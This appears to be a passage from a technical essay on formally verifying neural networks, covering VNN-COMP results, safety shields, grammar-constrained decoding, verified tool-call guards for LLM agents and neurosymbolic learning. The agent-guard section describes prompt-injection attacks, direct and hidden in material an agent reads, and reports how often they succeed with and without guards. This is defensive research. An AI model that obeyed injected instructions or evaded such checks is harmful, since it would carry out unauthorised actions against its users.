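Researchers have compared verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, with α,β-CROWN first. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, against twelve other tools. Vibecheck came second with 97% of the winner's score. Researchers at Stony Brook University had made it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

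A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150. The people who proposed each set of tasks chose its time limit, which ranged from 20 seconds per task for small sentence classifiers to an average of an hour for an aerospace network. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Here are some of its results:

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Tasks | Proofs | Counterexamples |
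|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Lifetime of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| TinyImageNet photo classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| VGG16 photo classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

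Verification of the ACAS Xu networks has improved greatly. Three tools solved every task within a limit of 116 seconds per task, and α,β-CROWN often needed only about two seconds, although on much better hardware than Reluplex had in 2017.

VGG16, the largest network in the competition, has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but the proofs about it cover much less. Each proof is about a single photograph and small changes to its pixels, in some tasks to only one pixel and in others to all of them. α,β-CROWN proved that no permitted change alters the label, a property called local robustness. Formally, a network is locally robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to every x′ whose values each differ from those of x by at most δ.

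The difficulty of a proof depends on δ, the size of the allowed input change, as well as on the size of the network, because most ReLUs stay on or stay off when the input changes only slightly. On one ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues found that a proof at one test point took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and four hours for δ = 0.1. This helps explain why a verifier can succeed on VGG16 yet fail on many tasks for vision transformers with one two-thousandth as many parameters. The transformer tasks were also harder because the team that proposed them had removed the easiest ones.

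Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or faulty counterexample. Agate did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN did so once. False proofs are harder to catch, because the organisers reject a claimed proof only if some verifier produces a valid counterexample. ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, 77 more than the winner. ACT may be right, but the proposers had removed most tasks with known counterexamples and warned that the remaining ones might not expose a faulty verifier. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want each verifier to output a proof that separate software can check, as proof checkers already do in mathematics.

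### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are hard for these methods because splitting them into cases does not make them linear. For each position in a text, their main component, the attention head, computes a list of numbers called a query and a similar list, called a key, for each earlier token (a word or piece of a word). It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average of information about the tokens. If the text can vary, the query and keys both vary, and their product is not linear in any region, however small.

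Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proved that bounding the output of a single attention head is NP-hard when the query can vary, even with only two tokens. If the query is fixed, or if the only permitted changes are substitutions from a given list of tokens, a computer can find the exact worst case efficiently. Ataei tested a new bounding method on every head of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The method's bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than those of linear bound propagation. It bounds each head separately and does not give a bound for the whole model.

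Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, went further and carried bounds through several layers of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) to test whether findings about attention heads hold for inputs close to the one studied. Earlier researchers had found two heads in GPT-2 small that detect repeated words. Zhang and colleagues could certify that one head kept its main target under tiny changes to the input in all 60 test sentences, but they could certify this for the other head in only one sentence.

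A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and Zhang and colleagues varied these numbers by at most about 0.002. They estimate that this is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certified region contains no actual change of wording. On GPT-2 medium, the method certified 41% of cases and took about 45 minutes for each, while an intensive search found no counterexample in 91%. The results for several layers also depend on an error term. The team had a provable limit for this term but used a tighter estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor, so these results are not strictly proofs.

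*BlockCert* (2025) applies related ideas to TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. It combines a theorem checked in Lean with error bounds measured on sample inputs, and its authors "do *not* claim a formal guarantee for all possible inputs". *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to bound the probability of rare unsafe behaviour rather than rule it out.

For comparison, GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as GPT-2 medium. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released openly in 2025, has about a trillion. The companies with the strongest models do not publish how many parameters those models have.

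### Properties that nobody can write down

Faster solvers and computers would raise all these limits, but they would not help where nobody can state the property to be proved. NVIDIA's 2016 steering network has 250,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of VGG16's, so a verifier might well handle its size. But a proof that the car never steers towards a pedestrian needs a definition of "pedestrian" in pixel values, a kind of specification that Seshia and colleagues saw no easy way to write. ACAS Xu avoids the problem because its inputs are physical quantities. "The intruder is near and approaching from the left" translates directly into ranges of distance, angle and heading.

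Local robustness became the usual property for image networks partly because it needs no such definition. The specification takes a photograph with a known label and requires the network to give that label to every image close to it in pixel values. It does not cover a photographed pedestrian seen in fog or from the other side of the road, because the pixels in those pictures are very different. In one set of competition tasks, the permitted changes correspond to real camera movements in a room, but the typical movements in the proposal are a hundredth of a millimetre and the typical rotations are 0.00025 degrees.

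Some researchers use another neural network to supply the missing definition of a realistic image. In a set of tasks from Stony Brook University, one network generates camera images of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as one network and tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The combined network takes as input the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, instead of thousands of pixels. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. Such a proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces a vehicle at night, the proof does not cover night driving, and there is still no specification of what a realistic image is.

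Language raises the same problem. The competition's 1,080 sentence tasks concern two small classifiers. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical queries. To specify "every way of asking this question", the proposers generated variants of a sentence by changing letters and words and having a language model paraphrase it. They converted each variant into a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box containing them all. A proof means the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The two best tools found a counterexample in 662 of the boxes and proved the other 418. However, a box may leave out a paraphrase that nobody generated, and it may contain points that match no sentence, so a counterexample need not be a real mistake. The proofs also do not cover the larger model that converts sentences into numbers.

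Words like "helpful" or "honest" are even harder to define formally. People can usually agree on whether a sentence asks about robots, but whether an answer is helpful depends on what the user wanted and on facts outside the text. Nobody has a formula for helpfulness, so even a verifier that could handle a trillion parameters couldn't prove that a network is helpful.

### One safe step and a whole safe journey

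Seshia and colleagues got around this problem by specifying the behaviour of the whole car, for example that it keeps its distance from other objects. But such a property concerns a whole drive, whereas the proofs so far concern a single output of a network.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes one-step from multi-step verification. One-step verification checks that, for every possible observation x in a set X, the policy's action f(x) is outside a set Y of unsafe actions. Multi-step verification checks that the system can never reach an unsafe state from any state in a given starting set.

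A policy can satisfy a safety property at every decision and still lead to an unsafe outcome. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. A verifier proves that the policy always brakes fully when an obstacle is less than 20 metres ahead. If the policy starts braking only then, the car hits the obstacle even though every decision satisfies the property. More generally, a policy's actions determine which situations it meets next, so small errors that are harmless individually can add up until no action is safe.

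The direct way to prove a whole journey safe is to compute which states the system can reach. Starting from a set of states, the verifier bounds the policy's possible actions, uses a model of the car and road to bound the next states, and repeats this for each step. Every bound is slightly too wide, and the excess compounds, so the set soon includes crashes that could never happen. If each step makes the set 5% wider than necessary, it is more than 11 times as wide as necessary after 50 steps. Splitting the set into smaller pieces tightens the bounds, but the number of pieces grows. The proof also holds only if the model of the car and road is accurate, which Marzari and colleagues list among the main open problems.

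Control theory provides a way to prove that a system stays safe however long it runs by reasoning about a single step. Engineers look for a barrier function, a function h of the state with three properties: h is at least 0 in every starting state, it is negative in every unsafe state, and whenever it is at least 0, it is still at least 0 after the policy's next action. If such a function exists, h never becomes negative, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. Lyapunov functions, which measure how far a system is from a resting state and must shrink over time, work in a similar way. In both cases, an ordinary network verifier can check the condition on a single step.

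In one group of competition tasks of this kind, tools had to prove that a controller for a small four-rotor drone moving in two dimensions stays stable. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 tasks, and no other tool solved more than nine. The combined network has only 275 parameters, and the part that models the drone's motion was trained to approximate the physics. In other groups, the state had between two and six variables. A barrier function for a car that sees through a camera would need a state that includes the road and other traffic, which again raises the problem of specifying what the camera sees.

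For complicated systems, engineers often have to learn h from data as another neural network, then verify that network too. Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". They also note that researchers have no standard set of tasks for comparing multi-step methods. Bastani and colleagues completed a multi-step proof for their simplified Pong game, but their policy was a 31-node tree and they had exact rules for how the ball moves.

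### Where proofs are practical

Researchers in this field can reply that many useful networks are small and have measurable inputs, and that these are often the networks whose failures kill people. Collins Aerospace, an American maker of aircraft systems, proposed one of the competition's sets of tasks. It wanted to give verification researchers a realistic example from future aircraft electronics, where authorities approve safety-critical functions only if developers use high-assurance design and verification methods. The company's three networks estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last from in-flight sensor readings. Engineers can state sensible requirements for such a network. For example, small errors in the readings should not change the estimate much, and if certain readings fall in a given range, the estimate should too. Seven of the 13 tools solved all 62 tasks.

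Verifiers have also been applied to networks that predict how to run a power grid at low cost. The specification, which comes from physics and equipment limits, requires that the power flowing into each point of the grid match the power flowing out and that no line carry more than its limit. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 tasks on such networks, which have up to 680,000 parameters. Like the ACAS Xu tasks, these use prototypes and research models, so they show that the proofs are feasible but not that working aircraft or grids depend on them.

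Failed proofs are also useful. They can produce counterexamples that testing might never have found, which engineers can examine and use in retraining. Some tools map the whole region in which a policy chooses an unsafe action. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact map for a collision-avoidance network took almost two hours, while an approximate method found 91% of the region in 13 seconds. Engineers can use the map to collect more training data where the policy fails.

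Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way to sort small photographs into ten classes. One network, trained for changes of up to 2/255 of each pixel's range, classified 84% of the photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved its answer robust to such changes for 66%. Another, trained for changes of up to 8/255, classified only 57% correctly, with proofs for 35%. Even a change of 8/255 is barely visible, so someone who wants the best possible classifier has little reason to train it this way.

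The paper that proposed the sentence tasks suggests using a small verified network to screen what users send to a large language model that nobody can verify. The proof would cover the screening network but not the large model's replies. Shields for reinforcement learning work similarly, but they check the policy's actions instead of its inputs.

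## Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield can guard a network of any size because it checks only the policy's actions. It also guarantees safety over a whole trajectory, which verifiers can rarely do for neural policies.

### Working backwards from disaster

To build a shield, Alshiekh and colleagues need a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. They write the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G p means that p holds at every step, and X p means that p holds at the next step. In their main example, an agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to save energy. The tank must never run dry or overflow, which they write as G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100). To limit wear, the valve must also stay closed for at least three seconds once it closes:

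G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

A matching formula covers opening the valve. The model specifies that each second up to one litre flows out and, while the valve is open, one to two litres flow in. It leaves out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, because that has no bearing on safety, so the agent has to learn it.

A computer then treats the problem as a game against an opponent who always picks the worst outcome the model permits. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review article, describes the calculation, which starts from the unsafe states:

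1. Mark every state that breaks the rule as lost.
2. Mark a state as lost if every action available there has at least one possible outcome that is already lost.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no new states.

The remaining states form the winning region, where the agent can always stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in this region.

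Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with cells numbered 1 to 5, and cell 5 is a stairwell. The robot can stay still, move one cell left, or move right, which carries it one or two cells. Cell 4 slopes, so any action there, even staying still, may slide the robot into cell 5. The calculation begins with cell 5 and adds cell 4, because no action there is sure to avoid the stairs. Cells 1 to 3 are not added, because the robot can safely stay still in them, so they form the winning region.

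The shield forbids moving right from cell 3, which leads to cell 4 or 5. It also forbids moving right from cell 2, because the robot may advance two cells and land in cell 4. Moving right from cell 1 leads to cell 2 or 3, so the shield allows it. A simpler safeguard that only blocked moves straight into cell 5 would let the robot move right from cell 2, after which it might be unable to avoid cell 5.

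By the same reasoning, the shield for the water tank blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, and six litres might flow in while none flowed out.

### Enforcement and encouragement

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings. In the first, a robot had to visit coloured squares in two grid worlds without hitting a wall or, in one of the worlds, a moving opponent. In the second, a car had to drive around a block without hitting the walls. The third was the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine collects divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The fourth was the water tank.

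The shielded agents never broke their safety rules. The shielded car learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, both kinds of agent found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In Seaquest, the shield made no difference to the score. Each shield for the grid worlds, the car and the tank took at most two seconds to build.

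In one grid world, the team also tried large penalties for unsafe actions instead of a shield. The agent still broke the rules during training and never reached the highest reward. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. An agent may accept a penalty for a large enough reward, and a policy that has learned to avoid penalties may still act unsafely in a new situation. Training language models on human preferences likewise encourages compliance but does not enforce it.

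The shield has to stay in place for as long as the agent operates. If it always replaces the agent's unsafe actions, the agent may never learn to avoid them, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep using the shield after training.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on the model, on perception and on the rule. If the corridor is more slippery than the model assumes and a move right can carry the robot three cells, the shield will still allow that move from cell 1, and the robot can end up in cell 4. If a faulty sensor reports cell 1 when the robot is in cell 2, the shield will allow a move that it should block. And because the rule covers only the stairs, the shield will let the robot run over a cat asleep in cell 2.

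In Alshiekh and colleagues' formulation, the shield depends explicitly on the model of the environment. If the environment ever does something the model rules out, the game counts as won, and the shield permits every action from then on.

Their Seaquest experiment avoided the problem of perception. The agent learned from images of the screen, but the shield took the submarine's depth, its oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the simulator. A car on a real road has no simulator, so its shield would need another component to detect pedestrians. As the 2025 review points out, a shield that keeps the system out of every state marked "collision" still cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

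### Why shields stayed small

The time needed to compute a shield grows in proportion to the size of the model, but the model grows very quickly as it tracks more variables. If a car's shield tracks two coordinates and a speed for each of eight nearby vehicles, and divides each of these 24 values into ten steps, the model has 10²⁴ states. The best methods in the 2025 review handle billions (about 10⁹). Engineers can shrink a model by removing whatever does not affect safety. Alshiekh and colleagues, for example, tracked only which walls were within 60 pixels of their car, but in traffic the position and speed of every nearby vehicle matter.

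The calculation is even harder when the agent observes only part of the state or when several agents act independently. Some versions of the problem are then undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. Researchers have extended shields to continuous quantities and begun to apply them to robots and self-driving cars, but Marzari and colleagues report that most demonstrations have been in small, discrete settings.

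Worst-case reasoning can also make a shield useless. Cell 4 counts as lost even if the robot slides only one time in a million. If every action carries some tiny risk, no state is safe and no such shield exists.

### Accepting some risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed shields that tolerate a small probability of disaster. In a common version, V(s) is the lowest probability of disaster that any policy can achieve from state s, and Q(s, a) is the lowest it can achieve after taking action a. The shield allows a if

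δ · Q(s, a) ≤ V(s).

With δ = 0.5, for example, an action may at most double the minimum risk.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule does not limit the total risk. One of its examples amounts to a journey with two optional shortcuts and an unavoidable final stretch, each with a 10% chance of a crash. The total risk is 10% with no shortcuts, 19% with one and 27.1% with both. Each time the agent reaches a shortcut, taking it raises the minimum risk from that point on from 10% to 19%, which is less than double, so the shield allows it. An agent that takes both shortcuts would therefore exceed a 20% limit on total risk, although the shield approved every step.

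A better formula cannot fully solve this, because Heck and colleagues proved that in some environments no shield can both keep the risk within a limit and leave every safe policy alone. Imagine that a coin toss sends an agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a deadly door, and that the permitted risk of death is 50%. A policy that takes the deadly door in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always kills the agent. When the agent tries to take the deadly door in the left room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the right one. Blocking the agent may therefore interfere with a safe policy, while allowing the deadly door in both rooms permits certain death.

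Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted safely wherever it did not go. It never blocks a safe policy, but the total risk can exceed the limit. Their pessimistic shield assumes the opposite and keeps the risk within the limit, but in experiments it allowed no more than a worst-case shield. They also build shields gradually from records of what the agent tries to do. These shields stay within the limit and block less, but may need very many records.

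Probabilistic guarantees often cover only a fixed number of steps, because small risks accumulate. A 1% risk at each step becomes a 99% risk over 500 steps.

### Grammars for language models

Shielding works much better when the environment is text. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each according to a list of probabilities. In grammar-constrained decoding, a program sets a token's probability to zero if adding it would make valid text impossible. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the winning region is the set of beginnings that can still be completed. Chiatti and colleagues describe such methods as "shield layers".

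Two of the three assumptions behind a shield hold exactly here. The model of the environment is correct because adding a token to a text has only one possible result, and perception cannot fail because the program has the exact text. Companies already use the method widely. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer it for JSON, a standard data format made of named fields. The customer supplies a schema that lists the fields and the type of value each must contain.

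Even here, a shield has to plan ahead, because models can usually write only a limited number of tokens. If three tokens remain and four brackets are still open, each needing its own token, the output is already bound to fail, like the robot in cell 4. Many decoders check only that some valid ending exists, however long. Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Within Your Bounds*, calculate how many tokens each partial text needs to reach a valid ending, and discard any token that would leave too few to finish. They proved that every output their method returns fits the grammar, and tested it on JSON, database queries and formulas of linear temporal logic.

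Output can have a valid form but incorrect content. For example, a refund request for €5,000 is as well-formed as one for €50. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models on extracting information into JSON. All of them produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none filled in more than 80.4% of the values correctly. When the provider enforced the schema for three models, the accuracy of the values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar gap for tool calls, which are structured requests to run an outside program. Enforcing a schema raised the share of valid calls from Qwen3-8B by 15.5 points, but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. For Llama and Mistral models, whose calls were already valid, it brought no improvement.

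Enforcement can also reduce accuracy. In *ExtractBench*, GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0% when it used the provider's enforced format.

### Rules for agents that use tools

When a language model acts as an agent, its tool calls can cancel bookings or move money. Developers often write the rules for such actions into the model's instructions, which encourage the model to follow them but can't force it to. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied what happens when the tools don't enforce those rules either. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers and changes records in a database. The cancellation tool, for example, cancels any existing booking, even when the airline's policy forbids it. In 78% of the failures of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the database ended up wrong although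 no tool had reported an error.

Reddy and colleagues added four short programs, called gates, that compare a proposed change with the database and reject it if it breaks a rule. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The larger GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the team did not repeat that test. In one task, a customer lies to obtain a cancellation. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs because the gate relies on the database instead of the customer's story. Agents without the gates succeeded at most once in 16 runs.

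The gates varied in accuracy. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all of them correctly. The baggage gate blocked 42, but 40 of those were part of the correct solution. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another such system, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness".

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) went further and proved that its checker applies its rules correctly. The paper places the system in the tradition of shielding. Its rules are written in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and can refer to earlier events, for example by requiring that the customer confirmed this exact exchange. LeanGuard blocks a call if information is missing, whereas the gates of Reddy and colleagues let a call through if they crash.

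Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. Besides τ²-bench they used DTap, a set of attacks that try to make an agent follow malicious instructions. In a direct attack the instructions are in the request itself, and in an indirect one they are hidden in material the agent reads. The table gives results for the version that tells the agent which rule it broke:

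| Measure | No guard | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls carried out (τ²-bench) | at least 33 | 0 |
| Tasks completed (τ²-bench) | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Successful direct attacks (DTap) | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Successful indirect attacks (DTap) | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary tasks completed (DTap) | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The zero in the first row counts only calls that the Lean rules forbid. Those rules cover only the part of the written policy that a program can check when the agent calls a tool. A language model that judged the agents against the full policy still found violations in 6.5% of guarded conversations and 9.7% of unguarded ones, though some of its verdicts were wrong.

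The last row shows that strict enforcement can block ordinary tasks as well as attacks. In the DTap test, agents had permission to read records but not to change them, so many ordinary tasks became impossible. In telecom, where those tasks rarely require changes, agents completed 75% of them with or without LeanGuard, which cut the success rate of direct attacks from 55.1% to 2.4%.

### When the rule ignores consequences

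LeanGuard and the gates check one call at a time, using current records and past events. They have no model of what will happen next, so they cannot compute a winning region. In the corridor, a checker like this could block moves into cell 5 but would let the robot move right from cell 2. A rule that limits each refund to €100 will allow twenty refunds of €100 unless another rule counts them.

A shield can still guarantee that no call forbidden by the rules will run, provided that every call passes through the checker and the records it uses are accurate. This holds however large the model is and however thoroughly an attacker has misled it. The guarantee is useful for actions that are harmful in themselves, such as paying an unknown account, but it does not cover harm in what the agent writes. In DTap's customer-service and travel tasks, attacks that worked through the text of a reply still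 succeeded 30.2% of the time with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) restores some of the planning ahead. Its agent first writes a plan for the whole task, and a verifier checks the plan against the rules before any tool runs. If the system later blocks a call, the agent can return to the verified plan instead of getting stuck. Across several benchmarks, the agents broke none of the specified rules and completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as agents using the best alternative methods.

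## Building logical rules into the learner

A shield corrects a learned policy from outside. Researchers in neurosymbolic learning instead built rules into the training. They hoped the network would then need fewer examples, and that people could check its answers by looking at the named facts it passed to a rule, such as "this is a red light".

### Adding handwritten digits

The programming language DeepProbLog can use a rule to train a network. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *DeepProbLog* with pictures of handwritten digits. The system receives two pictures and has to give the sum of the digits. Each training example is labelled only with the sum, so a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 5 together carry the label 8.

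The program consists of a neural network and a logical rule. The network takes one picture and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The rule defines the sum of pictures X and Y as Z if X shows the digit M, Y shows the digit N, and Z = M + N.

DeepProbLog treats each output of the network as the probability of a logical fact, such as "picture one shows a 0". Suppose the network gives picture one a probability of 0.9 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1, and gives picture two 0.2 and 0.8. The sum can be 1 in two ways:

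- Picture one is a 0 and picture two is a 1, with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.
- Picture one is a 1 and picture two is a 0, with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

The probability that the sum is 1 is therefore 0.74. More generally, DeepProbLog computes the probability of every possible world, meaning every combination of true and false facts, by multiplying the probabilities within it. It then adds up the probabilities of the worlds in which the answer holds.

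If the labelled sum is 1, training pushes the probability of 0.74 towards 1 by reducing the loss −log(0.74), which is about 0.30 and would be zero if the probability were 1. A small increase in the probability that picture one is a 0 raises the total by 0.8 times as much, because picture two is probably a 1. The same increase in the probability that picture one is a 1 raises the total by only 0.2 times as much. The rule passes 0.8 and 0.2 back to the network as a signal, and ordinary training methods use them to adjust the weights.

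The result is the same as labelling picture one as a 0 with 97% confidence, since 0.72/0.74 = 0.97. The rule has turned one label for the pair into an approximate label for each picture. The network needs many pairs to work out which digit is which. Two pictures with the sum 0 must both be 0s. Once the network recognises 0s, it can learn to recognise 1s from pairs with the sum 1, and so on up to 9.

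In a longer version of the work, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, compared this system with a plain neural network that looked at both pictures and chose one of the 19 possible sums:

| Training pairs | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

DeepProbLog's network only has to learn ten digits, while the plain network has to learn 100 combinations of them. But with 300 pairs, DeepProbLog's accuracy varied widely from run to run.

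The team then changed the program, but not the network, to add two-digit numbers. Without further training, DeepProbLog got 93.4% of the sums right. A plain network trained on 15,000 two-digit sums reached 60.9%, and one trained on 1,500 reached about 1%. When the team replaced 60% of the single-digit training labels with random numbers, DeepProbLog's accuracy fell only to 92.9%, while the plain network's fell to 52.7%.

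These results support the argument that structure helps a system generalise, but the conditions were very favourable. The rule for addition is exactly right for numbers of any length, and longer sums contain the same kinds of pictures as short ones. Part of the advantage came from processing each picture separately, which does not require logic. In 2018 Manhaeve and colleagues tried a network that processed each picture with the same layers before combining the results. It learned faster and was more accurate than the plain network, but DeepProbLog did better on both counts.

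### Rules as penalties

Logic Tensor Networks use rules in a looser way. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, let every statement have a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and trained the network to make a list of statements as true as possible. One of their examples classifies crabs by colour and sex from five body measurements. Besides labelled crabs, the network receives the rule that no crab is both blue and orange:

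∀x ¬(blue(x) ∧ orange(x)).

To calculate with such a rule, they replace "and" with multiplication and "not" with subtraction from 1. If the network considers a crab blue to degree 0.8 and orange to degree 0.3, the statement that it is not both has the truth value 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.76. "For all" becomes a kind of average over the n crabs,

1 − ((1/n) Σ (1 − aᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p),

where aᵢ is the truth value for crab i and p sets how strict the rule is. Suppose 99 crabs satisfy the rule completely and one breaks it completely. With p = 1 the rule counts as 0.99 true, with p = 2 as 0.90 true, and with p = 6 as 0.54 true. Training lowers the loss by raising these values, so the network can trade a violation of one rule against a gain elsewhere.

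Badreddine and colleagues chose this softness because many useful rules have exceptions. Friends of smokers tend to smoke, but a system that treated this as a strict law would fail on the first non-smoker who had a friend who smoked. Like a penalty for unsafe actions, though, a soft rule encourages compliance without enforcing it, so the trained network may still call a new crab both blue and orange. Engineers can build the simplest rules into the network's last layer. In another example, which classifies irises into three species, that layer forces the three truth values to add up to 1. Complicated rules are harder to build in this way.

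DeepProbLog keeps its rule in the system after training, so if the network outputs a 0 and a 1, the answer is always 1. As Marra and colleagues point out, people can then trace how an answer follows from the network's outputs and correct any that are wrong, although the trace does not explain why the network produced them.

Researchers still use the softer method. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) applies it to predictions about business processes such as loan applications.

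### The cost of counting worlds

Two digits have 100 possible combinations, but 20 digits have 10²⁰. A traffic scene described by 50 yes-or-no facts has 2⁵⁰ possible worlds, or about 10¹⁵. Weighted model counting adds up the probabilities of all the worlds in which a statement is true. It is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Even proving properties of ReLU networks, which only requires determining whether a single counterexample exists, is hard in the worst case.

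Many problems have a structure that makes the count much easier. To add 20 digits, a program can go through them one at a time and keep only the probability of each running total, which takes about 17,000 multiplications instead of 10²⁰. DeepProbLog tries to exploit such structure by compiling its rules into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications that it can reuse whenever the network's probabilities change. The time needed to evaluate the circuit is proportional to its size. In the worst case, that size grows exponentially with the length of the formula, and the system may run out of memory before training starts.

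Even small problems show some of this growth. In one experiment, Manhaeve and colleagues gave DeepProbLog a sorting program missing only the decision whether to swap two neighbouring numbers, which a network had to learn. The network reached perfect accuracy after 11 seconds of training on lists of two numbers, but needed 245 seconds on lists of six. A rival system did worse, failing to learn the task from lists of four.

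At a workshop held by the French research organisation CNRS in October 2026, neurosymbolic researchers discussed whether such costs rule out the whole approach. In the paper that followed, Marra and colleagues call it a misconception that these methods cannot scale. They list several ways to reduce the cost:

- Some algorithms calculate a lower and an upper limit on the probability and narrow the gap until time runs out, so the user always has a correct range.
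- Others sample some of the worlds, or train a second neural network to estimate the total.
- Circuits can run on graphics processors, which makes each evaluation faster but does not make the circuit smaller.
- In protein design, researchers replace one calculation over the whole molecule with many small ones, each about a part of the molecule given the rest. They can then train on samples with several thousand interacting amino acids.

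This answers the claim that nothing beyond toy problems is possible, but it does not restore everything the original method offered. Marra and colleagues acknowledge that exact calculation can remain infeasible and that approximations may weaken accuracy or guarantees. Approximating during training may only make the network learn a little worse, but approximating when the system is in use can undermine a guarantee that some event has a probability below one in a million.

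They also argue that the logical part need not be differentiable, meaning that small changes in its inputs need not produce small, measurable changes in its output. Requiring this would exclude most ordinary solvers, which return "yes" or "no", and only the network's weights need this kind of signal. In the digit example, a solver could calculate that picture one is a 0 with probability 0.97, and the network could then train on that number as a label. EM-NeSy, a recent method, works this way with any solver that can supply such probabilities. Another approach, abductive learning, uses a logic program to revise the network's guesses until they fit the rule, then trains the network on the revised guesses.

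The reply is correct and widens the choice of solvers. But computing the exact value of 0.97 requires the same counting as before, so the reply saves little work by itself. It also leaves open whether the network's facts mean what their names suggest.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Suppose a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network predicts whether each is present, and a rule turns those predictions into a decision. The training examples record only whether the car should stop. Marra and colleagues use this case, taken from earlier work by Marconato and others, to show how training can go wrong. The network may learn to label a pedestrian as a red light. The car still stops every time it should, so the training examples do nothing to correct the mistake.

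The mistake becomes dangerous when engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians. The new rule is right, but the network still sets "pedestrian" to false, so the ambulance drives on.

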